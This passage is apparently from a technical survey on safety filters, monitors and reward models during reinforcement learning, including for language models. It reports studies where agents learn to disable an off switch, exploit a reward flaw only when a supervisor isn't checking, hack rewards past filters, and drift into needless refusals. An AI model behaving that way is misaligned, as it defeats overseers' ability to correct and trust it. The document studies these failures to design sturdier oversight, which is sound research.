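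Computing Ω* exactly becomes impractical beyond about six continuous dimensions, and the car's observations have at least 40. Oh and colleagues therefore trained a cautious fallback policy and a function that estimates how safe a situation is. One filter used only this estimate. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could reach a standstill, which is known to be safe.

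The simulating filter allowed no violations in either task with any seed. The filter that relied on the estimate allowed some, but fewer than either baseline (SAC without a filter and a constrained algorithm that limits expected violations). With either filter, final returns matched or exceeded the baselines'. In *Circle*, the simulating filter also led to faster learning and a clearly higher return, probably because unfiltered cars that tried to drive fast often hit the wall.

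These results directly support the safety claim. They support the optimality claim less strongly, because the best possible return in these tasks is unknown and the comparison is only with other algorithms. The count of zero violations covers only the task policy's training. Training the fallback policy took another two million simulated steps, 20 times the budget for *Goal*.

### Filters that are too strict, wrong or changing

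Real filters are often too strict. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a verification method usually overestimates the range of states an action might lead to, so it never approves an unsafe action but may reject safe ones. Training is still safe and the learning problem is still fixed, but the learner chooses from a smaller set of actions and may miss the best safe policy. In an experiment on balancing a pole on a cart, reported in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), removing one term from the filter's training loss still produced a good filter, but the controller performed worse because the filter had become too restrictive.

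A filter that approves some unsafe actions breaks condition 1. The learning problem is still fixed, so an algorithm may converge as before, but it may converge to a policy that exploits the filter's mistakes. If an unsafe action missed by the filter earns a high reward, the best policy in the filtered MDP will use it. In the car tasks, the learner had little incentive to exploit such mistakes because a collision ended the episode and any further reward. Reward hacking is more dangerous in this respect because a hack that passes the filter earns full reward.

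When a filter changes during training, the learner no longer faces fixed rules. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, studied an agent crossing a grid in which some tiles may contain lava. The agent earned 10 for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava. Whenever it made a fatal move, their algorithm added that state-action pair to a table and blocked it from then on. Each new entry changes the learner's environment, and the policy's own mistakes determine which entries appear. This change is fairly harmless because the algorithm never removes an entry and the number of possible entries is finite, so the table must eventually stop growing and leave a fixed problem. Of the methods they tested, only this one quickly reached an optimal policy, while the same algorithm without the table mostly learned not to move. A filter that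 keeps training alongside an on-policy learner, as in *FAITH* (2026), has no such natural end point.

### Crediting the proposed action

When a filter overrides a proposal, the trainer can credit either the action the policy proposed or the one the system executed. In the filtered MDP, an on-policy learner's action is the proposal, and the executed action is part of the environment's response. The learner therefore credits the proposal, since the policy gradient is an average over actions drawn from the policy. An off-policy learner can credit the executed action instead, because it is designed to learn from actions that something else chose.

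*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a common class of on-policy algorithms, the updates are identical at every step whether the developer regards the filter as part of the policy or as part of the environment. In these algorithms, the policy is random and the advantages come from estimates of each state's value. Both updates use the log-probability of the proposed action, so the credit goes to that action rather than the executed one.

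An invented example with two actions shows the difference. A policy proposes a shortcut with probability 0.8 and a careful route with probability 0.2. The filter replaces every shortcut with the careful route, so the system always takes the careful route and earns the same reward each time. The table gives the average gradient on the shortcut's score, the number the policy converts into a probability. A positive gradient makes the shortcut more likely.

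| Action credited | Careful route earns 1 | Careful route earns −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 0 | 0 |
| Executed | −0.80 | +0.80 |
| Proposed, with a penalty of 0.5 per correction | −0.08 | −0.08 |

When credit goes to proposals and the reward is 1, a proposed shortcut raises the score by 0.2 and happens 80% of the time, while a proposed careful route lowers it by 0.8 and happens 20% of the time. These effects cancel on average, which is correct for the filtered system because both proposals lead to the same result.

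When executed actions get the credit, every rollout counts as a choice of the careful route. The policy learns to be careful if the reward is 1 and to prefer the shortcut if the reward is −1, even though the two columns differ only by a constant that doesn't affect which route is better. Such constants don't change a correct policy gradient, because ∇ log π_θ averages to zero over the policy's own actions, but it doesn't average to zero over actions that the filter chose. Subtracting the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, removes the dependence on the constant and, in this example, makes both gradients zero. But in general, crediting executed actions still doesn't give the gradient of the filtered return.

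### Dependence on the filter

Even with correct bookkeeping, the policy in the example still proposes the shortcut 80% of the time, which does no harm until someone removes the filter. Markgraf and colleagues trace the problem to what they call *action aliasing*. When a filter replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one, many unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action, next state and reward. These outcomes don't distinguish a slightly unsafe proposal from a very unsafe one, so nothing pushes the learner back towards safe proposals.

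Aliasing can also reinforce unsafe behaviour. If the replacement earns more than the policy's average action, the update makes the unsafe proposal that triggered it more likely. Applying a mask in the learner's update avoids this, because the forbidden action's score gets no direct gradient. This may partly explain why Huang and Ontañón's masked agents still behaved usefully without the mask, although they lost some of their return.

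The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. In the last row of the table, a penalty of 0.5 is enough to make the shortcut less likely, and adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change the result.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured both the dependence and the remedy on drones. They used PPO to train controllers for a simulated Crazyflie quadrotor to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. The highest possible return was 250. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so tracking it perfectly would have meant leaving that area. Their filter used a model of the drone to plan 20 steps ahead and changed each command as little as safety required. During filtered training, they also started every episode from a state the filter could keep safe and subtracted α times the squared size of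 each correction from the reward. They trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting points.

| Training | Return with filter on | Return with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The controller that performed best with the filter on was nearly useless without it. Raising α from 1 to 10 reduced the filtered return by less than 2% and, on average, removed this dependence on the filter. The filter was still necessary, because without it returns at α = 10 varied much more (a standard deviation of 50, against 14 with the filter) and every version broke the safety constraints at least some of the time. Controllers trained without a filter also lost about 10% of their return when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues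 turned one on.

The main benefit of filtered training was safety during training. The drone broke a constraint in about 0.2% of training steps, compared with 83% without a filter or penalty. In tests on a real drone with the filter on, filtered training improved performance little more than a simple penalty for breaking constraints did. The controller trained with α = 1 had an average return of 316 out of a possible 375, compared with 312 for one trained with only the penalty and 264 for one trained with neither.

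Later tests confirm that agents trained with only a filter come to depend on it. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained agents to cross a flat area with obstacles and tested them in 1,000 random layouts. Agents trained with only a filter succeeded 98.8% of the time with the filter on and 38.7% with it off. Agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty succeeded 51.4% of the time, so filtered training left agents worse at the unfiltered task than ordinary training did. Adding a penalty to filtered training raised success with the filter off to 92.7%. But agents trained with only the penalty succeeded 91.9% of the time, which suggests that agents learned safe behaviour almost entirely from the penalty, while the filter prevented accidents during training.

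Penalties don't always work so well. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, simulated three robots crossing paths among four obstacles. Robots trained with SAC behind a filter reached every goal once the filter was removed, but collided in 98.3% of episodes. With Yang and colleagues' penalty method, they collided in 44.0% of episodes but reached only 11.4% of their goals, apparently because every route through a crowded space incurs the penalty.

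Gadipudi and colleagues identify a second cause of dependence besides aliasing. A good filter keeps near-collisions out of the training data, so the policy doesn't learn how to escape them. Switching to an off-policy method that learns only from executed actions reduced collisions to 8.0%, but when they tested the same policies in teams of 16, every episode had a collision. To fill the gap in the data, they generated artificial near-collision states, computed the filter's action in each, and trained the policy to imitate those actions. Policies trained with both changes and using only local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 episodes on the kinds of scene they had trained on, and collided in 7.0% of episodes with 16 robots. This remedy requires a filter that outputs good actions in states the policy has never visited.

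Teaching a policy to avoid forbidden actions can also discourage it from taking them where they are allowed. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) analyses this effect in policies that have to learn for themselves which actions are invalid. Updates that discourage an invalid action in one state can spread through the network's shared features and suppress the same action in unvisited states where it is valid. When developers can keep the filter in deployment, *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends training with the same filter, so that the policy learns strategies that rarely trigger it.

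### Which language-model components qualify

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. A fixed blocklist meets the premise of fixed rules because the text alone determines which tokens it forbids. It masks those tokens before sampling, so the proposed and executed tokens are the same. The learner must compute its update from the masked probabilities, or it will repeat the naive masking that did worse in *Gym-μRTS*. A fixed instruction in the prompt also meets the premise if it stays there during the update and after deployment, because it is then part of the state.

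A classifier counts as a fixed filter if it reads only the text, keeps the same weights and threshold, and replaces flagged outputs with a fixed response, such as a standard refusal. The policy update must then use the probability of the text the policy wrote, not that of the replacement. A classifier that reads activations can also count if a frozen copy of the model produces those activations by processing the text again.

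Discarding flagged rollouts is a less obvious case, because the distribution of the survivors depends on how often the policy triggers the classifier. A short calculation shows that the problem is still an ordinary one. For a given prompt, the gradient of the survivors' expected reward is

E[(R − R̄) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x)],

where the average is over the survivors and R̄ is their mean reward. Apart from clipping, rescaling and the drift penalty, this is the GRPO update, as long as the trainer computes the group mean after discarding the flagged rollouts. But the objective takes no account of how many rollouts the classifier flags, so the policy may continue to produce them and come to depend on the classifier, just as the drones depended on their filter.

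None of these components is a perfect filter. A model can express harmful content in permitted tokens, and a blocklist also forbids harmless uses of the tokens on it. A classifier makes both kinds of error, and the model may learn hacks that it misses. The theorem's claims about safety and optimality therefore don't apply. Little of its convergence claim transfers either, because no general convergence proof covers a large language model trained with GRPO. But with the right bookkeeping, a fixed component still adds no changing rule of its own to the training loop.

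Steering fails even this test. So do monitors that use the current model's activations, classifiers that developers retrain on recent rollouts, and blocklists that developers extend after reading the model's outputs. With any of these, the same proposal can have different consequences early and late in training because the policy has changed.

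## Safety components that change with the policy

When a safety component changes with the policy, the learner's progress helps change the rules it faces. Whether this feedback loop settles depends partly on how strongly the component responds to the policy and partly on how the learning algorithm treats actions the policy didn't choose.

### Actions that depend on the whole policy

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) describes this situation with a *modified-action Markov decision process*. It adds to an ordinary MDP a function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the system executes action a in state s when the policy is π. Without a safety component, this probability is π(a | s). With a fixed filter, it depends on the policy only through the policy's action probabilities in the current state. The definition also allows it to depend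 on anything else about the policy, including its behaviour in other states and its hidden activations. For example, a supervisor might try to interpret a network's activations and let the agent proceed only if they look acceptable. Steering also fits the definition, because two networks with identical output probabilities can have different activations and so respond differently to the same steering vector.

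Langlois and Everitt call π the *virtual* policy and P_A(· | π, s) the *empirical* policy. These correspond to the learner and the sampler. Three of the four algorithms they compare keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After the system executes a, earns R and reaches state s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards

R + γ·Q(s′, a′),

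where γ is the discount factor. The algorithms differ in their choice of the next action, a′.

| Algorithm | Next action a′ in the update | On-policy? | Where it converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The action with the highest value | No | The best policy for an environment with no modification |
| Virtual Sarsa | A fresh draw from the virtual policy | Yes | The same policy as Q-learning |
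| Empirical Sarsa | The action the system executes next | Yes | A policy that plans for later modifications but ignores the present one, if such a policy exists |
| Evolution strategies | None; it compares the total rewards of whole policies | Yes | The best policy with the modification in place, unless the search gets stuck |

The convergence results for the three table-based algorithms assume that the system keeps executing every action in every state. Ordinary exploration doesn't ensure this, because a safety component may always block a particular action.

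A policy can avoid modification by moving to states where the component interferes less (for instance, by disabling an off switch) or by changing its own behaviour so that the component isn't triggered. Evolution strategies can learn both, since either can raise total reward. Empirical Sarsa can learn only to move to other states. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have no incentive to do either.

### Learning under an overseer

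Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a small environment with an imperfect supervisor. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. It can then complete the task as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. When the agent reaches reality, the supervisor first runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real one to abort, which carries a penalty of 3.

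For each algorithm, all 100 training runs ended with the same policy. The table also lists each policy's expected reward, calculated from these rules.

| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but has to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but has to abort | 0.6 |
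| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality would earn 1.8. The three table-based algorithms began with this honest policy because of how the code broke ties between actions, then abandoned it for policies that earned less. When the supervisor forces an abort, the update lowers the value of aborting but not of exploiting, so exploiting still looks attractive to the agent. Evolution strategies needed far more data but found the highest-earning policy, which behaves well only when the supervisor is checking. Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the safest of the four despite their low rewards, because their failed attempts show the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

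Ignoring modifications isn't always safer. Langlois and Everitt also tested algorithms in two gridworlds, small environments where an agent moves between squares, adapted from Leike and colleagues' *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In one, a supervisor may stop the agent before it reaches its goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but most of its moves are then random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. An algorithm can do the right thing in both only if the developer decides, for each kind of interference, whether it counts as part of the environment. The developer can't make that choice for a component that reads the whole policy.

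Orseau and Armstrong had proved part of this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They showed that interruptions that temporarily replace the policy with a fixed alternative affect what ordinary Sarsa learns, but not what Q-learning learns. They also gave a modified Sarsa that avoids this effect. Langlois and Everitt extended the Q-learning result to modifications that depend on the policy in any way.

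### A problem with no solution

Leike and colleagues suggested that Q-learning and Sarsa respond differently because only Sarsa is on-policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it is on-policy but converges to the same policy as Q-learning. An example in Langlois and Everitt's appendix shows the difference between the on-policy algorithms even more clearly.

The environment has one state and three actions. Actions 1 and 2 end the episode, with rewards of 2 and −2 respectively. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns to the same state. The discount factor is 0.9. The safety component replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy chooses action 3 with probability 1.

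Empirical Sarsa can settle only on a policy that always chooses the action with the highest value, where the values take later modifications into account. Action 2 is never the best, so let p be the probability of action 3 and 1 − p that of action 1. If p is below 1, the component does nothing, and the value of action 3 satisfies

Q(3) = 1 + 0.9·[2(1 − p) + p·Q(3)], which gives Q(3) = (2.8 − 1.8p)/(1 − 0.9p).

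This is 2.8 when p is 0 and approaches 10 as p approaches 1. It always exceeds 2, the value of action 1, so the policy should choose action 3 every time. But then p is 1 and the component intervenes, which lowers the value of action 3 to 1 + 0.9·(−2) = −0.8, so the policy should choose action 1. No value of p satisfies the equations. A learner that recomputed the values exactly and switched to the best action each round would alternate between actions 1 and 3 forever, much like the threshold cycle in performative prediction.

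The other two on-policy algorithms respond differently to the same component. Virtual Sarsa's equations do have a solution, in which action 3 is worth 10 and the policy always chooses it. The component always overrides that choice, so the system executes action 2 and earns −2. Evolution strategies search for the highest total reward, which is (2 − p)/(1 − 0.9p) for p below 1. This reward rises from 2 towards 10 as p approaches 1 and drops to −2 when p reaches 1. No policy is therefore the best, but the search can get arbitrarily close to 10 by choosing action 3 almost every time, which keeps p just below the trigger. A language model never gives an output a probability of exactly 1, but a monitor that intervenes above a lower threshold can create the same kind of drop.

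Developers do not train language models with any of these algorithms. GRPO, which they do use, descends from REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which Langlois and Everitt included in one further test. Three actions gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the component executed each one with probability proportional to exp(−3π(a)), so the more the policy favoured an action, the less likely the component was to execute it. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst action and earned 0.55. The three table-based algorithms put all their probability on the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its probability almost evenly between the best two actions and earned −0.54, less than the 0 it would have earned by choosing uniformly at random. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to later work.

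### Environments that respond to the policy

Another way to describe a component that depends on the policy is to treat it as part of an environment that changes whenever the policy does. If the component replaces a proposed action a with φ_π(s, a), the learner faces the transition rule

P_π(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ_π(s, a)).

This is the filtered MDP of a fixed filter, except that the filter now depends on the policy π. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) studies the general case, in which both the transitions P_π and the rewards r_π depend on the policy. A policy is performatively stable if no other policy would get more reward in the environment that the stable policy produces. Perdomo and colleagues had already compared repeated retraining to off-policy learning, because the agent collects data with one policy and then finds the best policy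 for those data offline.

Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its *occupancy* d(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that it takes action a in state s. The total over all states and actions is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. Expected reward is linear in the occupancy, which makes the optimization simpler but leaves it without the curvature that the contraction theorem requires. Mandal and colleagues add curvature with a regularization term. In each round, the learner maximizes

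Σ d(s, a)·r(s, a) − (λ/2)·‖d‖²

over all occupancies that are possible under the current transitions. The penalty favours spreading visits evenly over states and actions.

Two constants measure sensitivity. When the occupancy changes by some distance, the rewards change by at most ε_r times that distance and the transitions by at most ε_p times it. With S states, Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point of the regularized problem if

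λ > 12·S^(3/2)·(2ε_r + 5S·ε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

This bound can be extremely loose. For 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9, a reward sensitivity of 0.01 and fixed transitions, it requires λ to be about 76,000. At that weight, the loop settles because the learner has practically stopped responding to reward. If there are also four actions per state and every reward is between 0 and 1, the rewards can move the occupancy by at most 0.00008, out of a total of 10.

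A simpler argument shows that this example needs little regularization. Because the transitions are fixed, the set of possible occupancies is the same in every round, and the regularized optimum is the point in that set closest to r/λ. The set is convex, so projecting two points onto it can't move them further apart. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between two occupancies by at most ε_r/λ, and retraining converges for any λ above 0.01.

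Later theory comes much closer to this figure. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) studies problems whose rewards and transitions are linear in a set of known features. Applied to the same example, with one feature for each state-action pair, its theorem requires λ to exceed about 0.03. Changes in the transitions matter more for safety components, but they are harder to handle. A component that changes the executed action changes the transitions, and with them the set of possible occupancies. When transitions change, the theorem also puts a fixed limit on their sensitivity, so stronger regularization can't compensate for a component that responds too strongly.

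Mandal and colleagues ran their experiments in a gridworld that resembles oversight. One agent chose each move, and a group of other agents could override it by majority vote. After each round, the group adjusted to the first agent's new policy, and a parameter β set how sharply it responded. Retraining failed to converge with λ = 1 and β = 200, and with β = 10 it converged only if λ was large enough. Repeated gradient ascent converged with small steps and diverged with large ones. These gradient steps changed the occupancy directly, whereas most RL algorithms change the policy's parameters. Mandal and colleagues warn that policy-gradient methods might not converge to a stable point in a changing environment.

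Several papers relax the original assumptions. Rank and colleagues let the environment adjust gradually over multiple deployments, and Pollatos and colleagues allow some of the feedback to be corrupted. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is about finding a performatively optimal policy instead of a stable one.

Mixtures of policies help less in performative reinforcement learning than in performative prediction, where Farina and Perdomo could find a stable mixture no matter how the data responded. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, proves that without limits on the environment's response, a learner can find only a locally stable mixture. Local stability weights each state by how often the deployed policies visit it. Unlike global stability, it doesn't account for the different states that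 another policy would reach.

A two-stage task shows the difference between local and global stability. At each stage, one of two actions is safe and the other ends the episode in failure. Action 1 is safe at both stages in half of all episodes, and action 2 is safe at both stages in the other half. A policy that picks at random succeeds a quarter of the time, and changing its behaviour at only one stage doesn't change that rate. But a policy that always takes action 1 succeeds half the time, so picking at random is locally stable but not globally stable. Mandal proves that if the environment responds to each policy by making the task as hard for it as possible, no mixture can remove this gap.

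Global stability is approximately achievable if the transition probabilities for every policy, state and action differ from a fixed reference by at most ε_P in total. Mandal's algorithm then finds a mixture that is globally stable up to an error of γε_P/(1 − γ)³, plus a term that shrinks with training. This result doesn't restrict the rewards, and it allows the transitions to change abruptly within that bound. For γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, however, the error is 9, while rewards between 0 and 1 can add up to at most 10. Mandal also proves that on some problems, no algorithm with a limited number of rollouts can get the error below γε_P/(8(1 − γ)), which is about 0.011 here. The lowest achievable error could be anywhere between these two numbers.

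### A monitor that overreacts

An invented monitor shows how the strength of a response can make a loop unstable. Let x be the policy's deviation from the intended behaviour. When x is positive the policy takes too many shortcuts, and when x is negative it is so cautious that it refuses legitimate ones. At the start of each round, the monitor measures x and shifts the rollouts by −kx. The learner then fits the shifted rollouts exactly, so the next policy's deviation is

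x′ = (1 − k)x.

| Round | k = 0.5 | k = 1.5 | k = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | −0.125 | −3.375 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 5.0625 |

With k = 0.5, the policy approaches the intended behaviour steadily. With k = 1.5, the monitor overcorrects each time, but the errors still shrink. With k = 2.5, each correction produces a larger error in the opposite direction. The intended behaviour, x = 0, is a stable point in all three cases, but retraining reaches it only if k is between 0 and 2. This agrees with the contraction theorem, which for a squared loss requires the sensitivity, here |1 − k|, to be below 1.

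Real monitors can't apply corrections of unlimited size. If the shift can't exceed 1 in either direction and k is 2.5, a deviation of 0.1 grows to about 0.51 over four rounds, and the policy then alternates between 0.51 and −0.49. A developer would see the policy switch between taking too many shortcuts and being too cautious, without either problem getting worse.

When a loop has a delay, weaker corrections are enough to make it unstable. Suppose the monitor bases its shift on the previous round's deviation, so that x_{t+1} = x_t − k·x_{t−1}. The deviations now die out only if k is between 0 and 1. With k = 1, which removes the error in one round when there is no delay, two initial deviations of 1 are followed by 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, and the cycle repeats. Since rollouts in large training runs can lag behind the weights, a correction that works in a small synchronous experiment may be too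 strong at scale.

### Reward models retrained on the policy's output

In iterative reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers regularly retrain the reward model, which predicts human preferences and supplies the policy's reward. They use new outputs from the policy, so that retraining corrects the reward model's errors on the kinds of output the policy currently produces. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses this as a leader–follower game. The policy, with weights θ, is the leader. The reward model is the follower, and it responds with the parameters φ*(θ) that best fit the labels on the policy's outputs.

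If J(θ, φ) is the policy's regularized reward, its full gradient with respect to θ has two parts:

∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)·(dφ*/dθ).

The first is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, which Gauthier and colleagues call *parameter steering*, accounts for the effect of the policy's outputs on the next reward model. Standard iterative RLHF omits it. They show that the full gradient is equivalent to an ordinary policy gradient with a modified reward,

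r(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩.

Here I(x, y) is the change in the reward model's parameters when output y gets slightly more weight in the reward model's training data, and g is the direction in parameter space that most increases the policy's average score. An output gets a bonus if training on it would raise the policy's average score under the next reward model.

Gauthier and colleagues argue that such a bonus discourages reward hacking, even though it might seem to encourage manipulation. If the reward model overrates an output, accurate labels will lower its score at the next retraining, so a policy that accounts for future retraining gains less from producing it. Their simplified version of the term shows this most clearly. For a squared error and a true value U, it equals −(r − U)·‖∇r‖², where ∇r is the gradient of the score r with respect to the reward model's parameters. An output that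 scores 8 but is worth 3 gets a penalty, and an underrated one gets a bonus. The simplification considers only an output's effect on its own score. In the exact term, training on an overrated output could also raise the scores of others, so the correction isn't guaranteed to have the right sign.

Without the term, the policy can keep moving towards outputs that the reward model overrates, and by the time retraining has corrected those scores, the policy has moved on to others. Gauthier and colleagues call the result *alignment collapse*. The loop does converge in the case they solve exactly, which has a linear reward model, a policy that computes its best response each round, and a small learning rate. The policy moves along the line set by the initial reward model, passes the best point on that line and settles beyond it, so convergence does not guarantee a good outcome here, as in performative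 prediction.

*Foresighted policy optimization* adds an approximation of the missing term to the policy's objective. One version uses the formula above and requires each output's true value. The other compares the reward model's scores before and after its latest update, and treats a drop in score as a sign that the model had overrated the output.

The first version was tested on a simulated task with ten-dimensional actions and a small neural network as the reward model. Standard training approached the best action and then drifted away, while the corrected version came close to it. Two simpler changes also largely removed the problem: enlarging the network's two hidden layers from 32 units to 256, and training the reward model on all past data instead of the latest 50 samples. Keeping 500 samples didn't consistently help. At least in this task, collapse seems to have come from a reward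 model that was too small or was trained only on recent data, not from retraining itself.

Gauthier and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy generated eight short answers to a prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one. Another language model then judged the final policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the version that uses true values beat standard training 63.2% of the time, and the version that compares scores beat it 54.6% of the time.

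These results are limited evidence about human preferences because the "true" values came from a frozen copy of the initial language model, which rated each answer by the probability it assigned to the text. The stronger version may therefore have won partly because it kept the policy close to its starting point. The comparison also shows only which final model the judge preferred, not whether standard training had collapsed.

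### A filter trained on replayed data

*FAITH*, from October 2026, trains a robot's safety filter and its policy together. A safety critic network estimates the worst harm that will follow an action if the robot then behaves as safely as possible. The filter learns to change each proposed action as little as it can while keeping this estimate below a limit. The policy learns with PPO from filtered rollouts and receives only the task reward. The filter stays fixed during each policy update, so each update takes place in an ordinary filtered MDP that changes only between updates.

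In this design, the policy feeds back into the critic only by changing which situations the critic sees. The critic tries to predict the harm that would follow an action if all later behaviour were as safe as possible, so the correct answer doesn't depend on the current policy. To limit the remaining feedback, *FAITH* trains the critic and the filter on a large store of past experience, including unsafe and nearly unsafe moments that the current policy may no longer produce. On some rollouts, a separate backup policy that tries to minimize harm takes control. These rollouts go into the store, but the task policy never trains on them.

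The store wasn't enough to maintain *FAITH*'s safety rate without rollouts of the backup policy. In a simple task, a point accelerates along a line and has to stay between two limits, while the reward encourages it to cross them. *FAITH* stayed safe in every test episode that started from a position where safety was possible. When filtered rollouts of the task policy replaced those of the backup policy, the safety rate fell to an average of 84% and varied widely between runs. In a simulated driving task, the same change reduced it from 100% to 97.7%. Safety probably fell because the critic's estimates became unreliable for actions that were rare in its training data.

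Training the filter and the policy together didn't reduce performance in these tests. A new policy trained with a frozen copy of the finished filter did about as well as the original, with safety rates of 99.98% in the first task and 100% in the second. On a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, *FAITH* kept 99.95% of walking episodes safe and retained 97% of the return achieved without a filter.

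The accompanying theorem covers only a perfect filter, so it doesn't show that joint training converges. The experiments on the two small tasks don't settle the question either, because the evaluation used the safest of three checkpoints, from rounds 1,800, 1,900 and 2,000 of training. Choosing the safest checkpoint can hide the oscillation that an overreacting component would cause.

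## How altered rollouts shift the update and compound over rounds

A fixed safety component can still distort training if the update doesn't account for it. With a fixed filter, crediting the action the learner proposed avoids this distortion. Steering leaves no separate proposal to credit, so the update has only the sampler's rollout and the learner's own probabilities for it.

How altered rollouts change the learner depends on the learning rule. A learner that imitates its rollouts takes on the component's effect again in every round, whereas a learner that compares the rewards of its rollouts may take on none of it. Two small models illustrate why. They are derived here, not taken from published results, and they leave out clipping and the drift penalty.

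### Imitating altered rollouts

Suppose a policy shows some behaviour, such as refusing a request, in a share p of its rollouts. The log-odds of the behaviour are L = log(p/(1 − p)). Whenever the component is on, it adds a fixed amount d to L, which multiplies the odds by e^d. In each round, the policy generates many rollouts, and the developer refits it until the fitted model shows the behaviour as often as the rollouts do. In the table, L′ is the policy's log-odds after the refit, without the component. The last column assumes that p starts at 1% and that the component triples the odds.

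| Component on | A good fit requires | Change in L per round | Policy's rate after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| In generation only | L′ = L + d | +d | 71% |
| In the fit only | L′ + d = L | −d | 0.004% |
| In both | L′ + d = L + d | 0 | 1% |
| In neither | L′ = L | 0 | 1% |

When the component is on only during generation, the refitted policy reproduces the boosted rate without the component, which then boosts it again. The odds triple each round, so a rate of 1% rises to 2.9%, 8.3%, 21%, 45% and 71% over five rounds. The first two rounds add only 7 percentage points and the next three add 63, so a developer who checked early would see little cause for concern.

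When the component is active only while the policy is fit to the rollouts, it supplies part of the behaviour being fit. The policy therefore learns less of that behaviour and shows less of it than the rollouts did once the component is turned off.

A suppressing component has a negative d, which reverses both drifts. Steering during generation that cuts the odds of cheating to a third would take an imitating learner's cheating rate from 1% to 0.004% in five rounds. Applying the same steering only in the fit would raise the rate to 71%, because the policy would have to overcome the steering to match its rollouts. If steering against cheating during generation also tripled the odds of a needless refusal, needless refusals would rise from 1% to 71% over the same five rounds.

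When the component is on only during generation, the retraining map is G(L) = L + d. Its slope is exactly 1, so retraining doesn't change the distance in log-odds between two policies. The loop is therefore at the boundary of the convergence condition, like the counterexample that Perdomo and colleagues give for ε = 1. No finite value of L is stable unless d is zero.

On the probability scale, the threefold boost is p′ = 3p/(1 + 2p), which has stable points at 0 and 1. The slope is 3 at 0 and 1/3 at 1, so the loop moves away from 0 and towards 1. A penalty for moving away from a reference model would lower the slope in log-odds below 1 and create a stable point between 0 and 1. If the rollouts came from a frozen generator, the boost would not compound.

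A slope of 1 also means that nothing corrects chance changes in a behaviour's rate, even with no component. If a policy shows a behaviour in 1% of its rollouts, there is an 8% chance that a round of 256 rollouts contains no examples of it. An exact refit to that round would then remove the behaviour permanently.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a more general version of this drift. In their model, users of an image generator pick a favourite from K candidates, and the developer trains the next generator on the favourites. If output x has reward r(x) and K is very large, then

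p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · e^{r(x)} / E[e^r],

where the average is over the current model's outputs. Each round multiplies every output's probability by a fixed factor and rescales the total to 1. The threefold boost is the case where e^r is 3 for outputs with the behaviour and 1 for all others. With fewer candidates the effect is weaker: at K = 4, the same preference only doubles the rate of a rare output. If the first generator had some chance of producing outputs with the highest reward, the loop converges to those outputs and loses all the rest.

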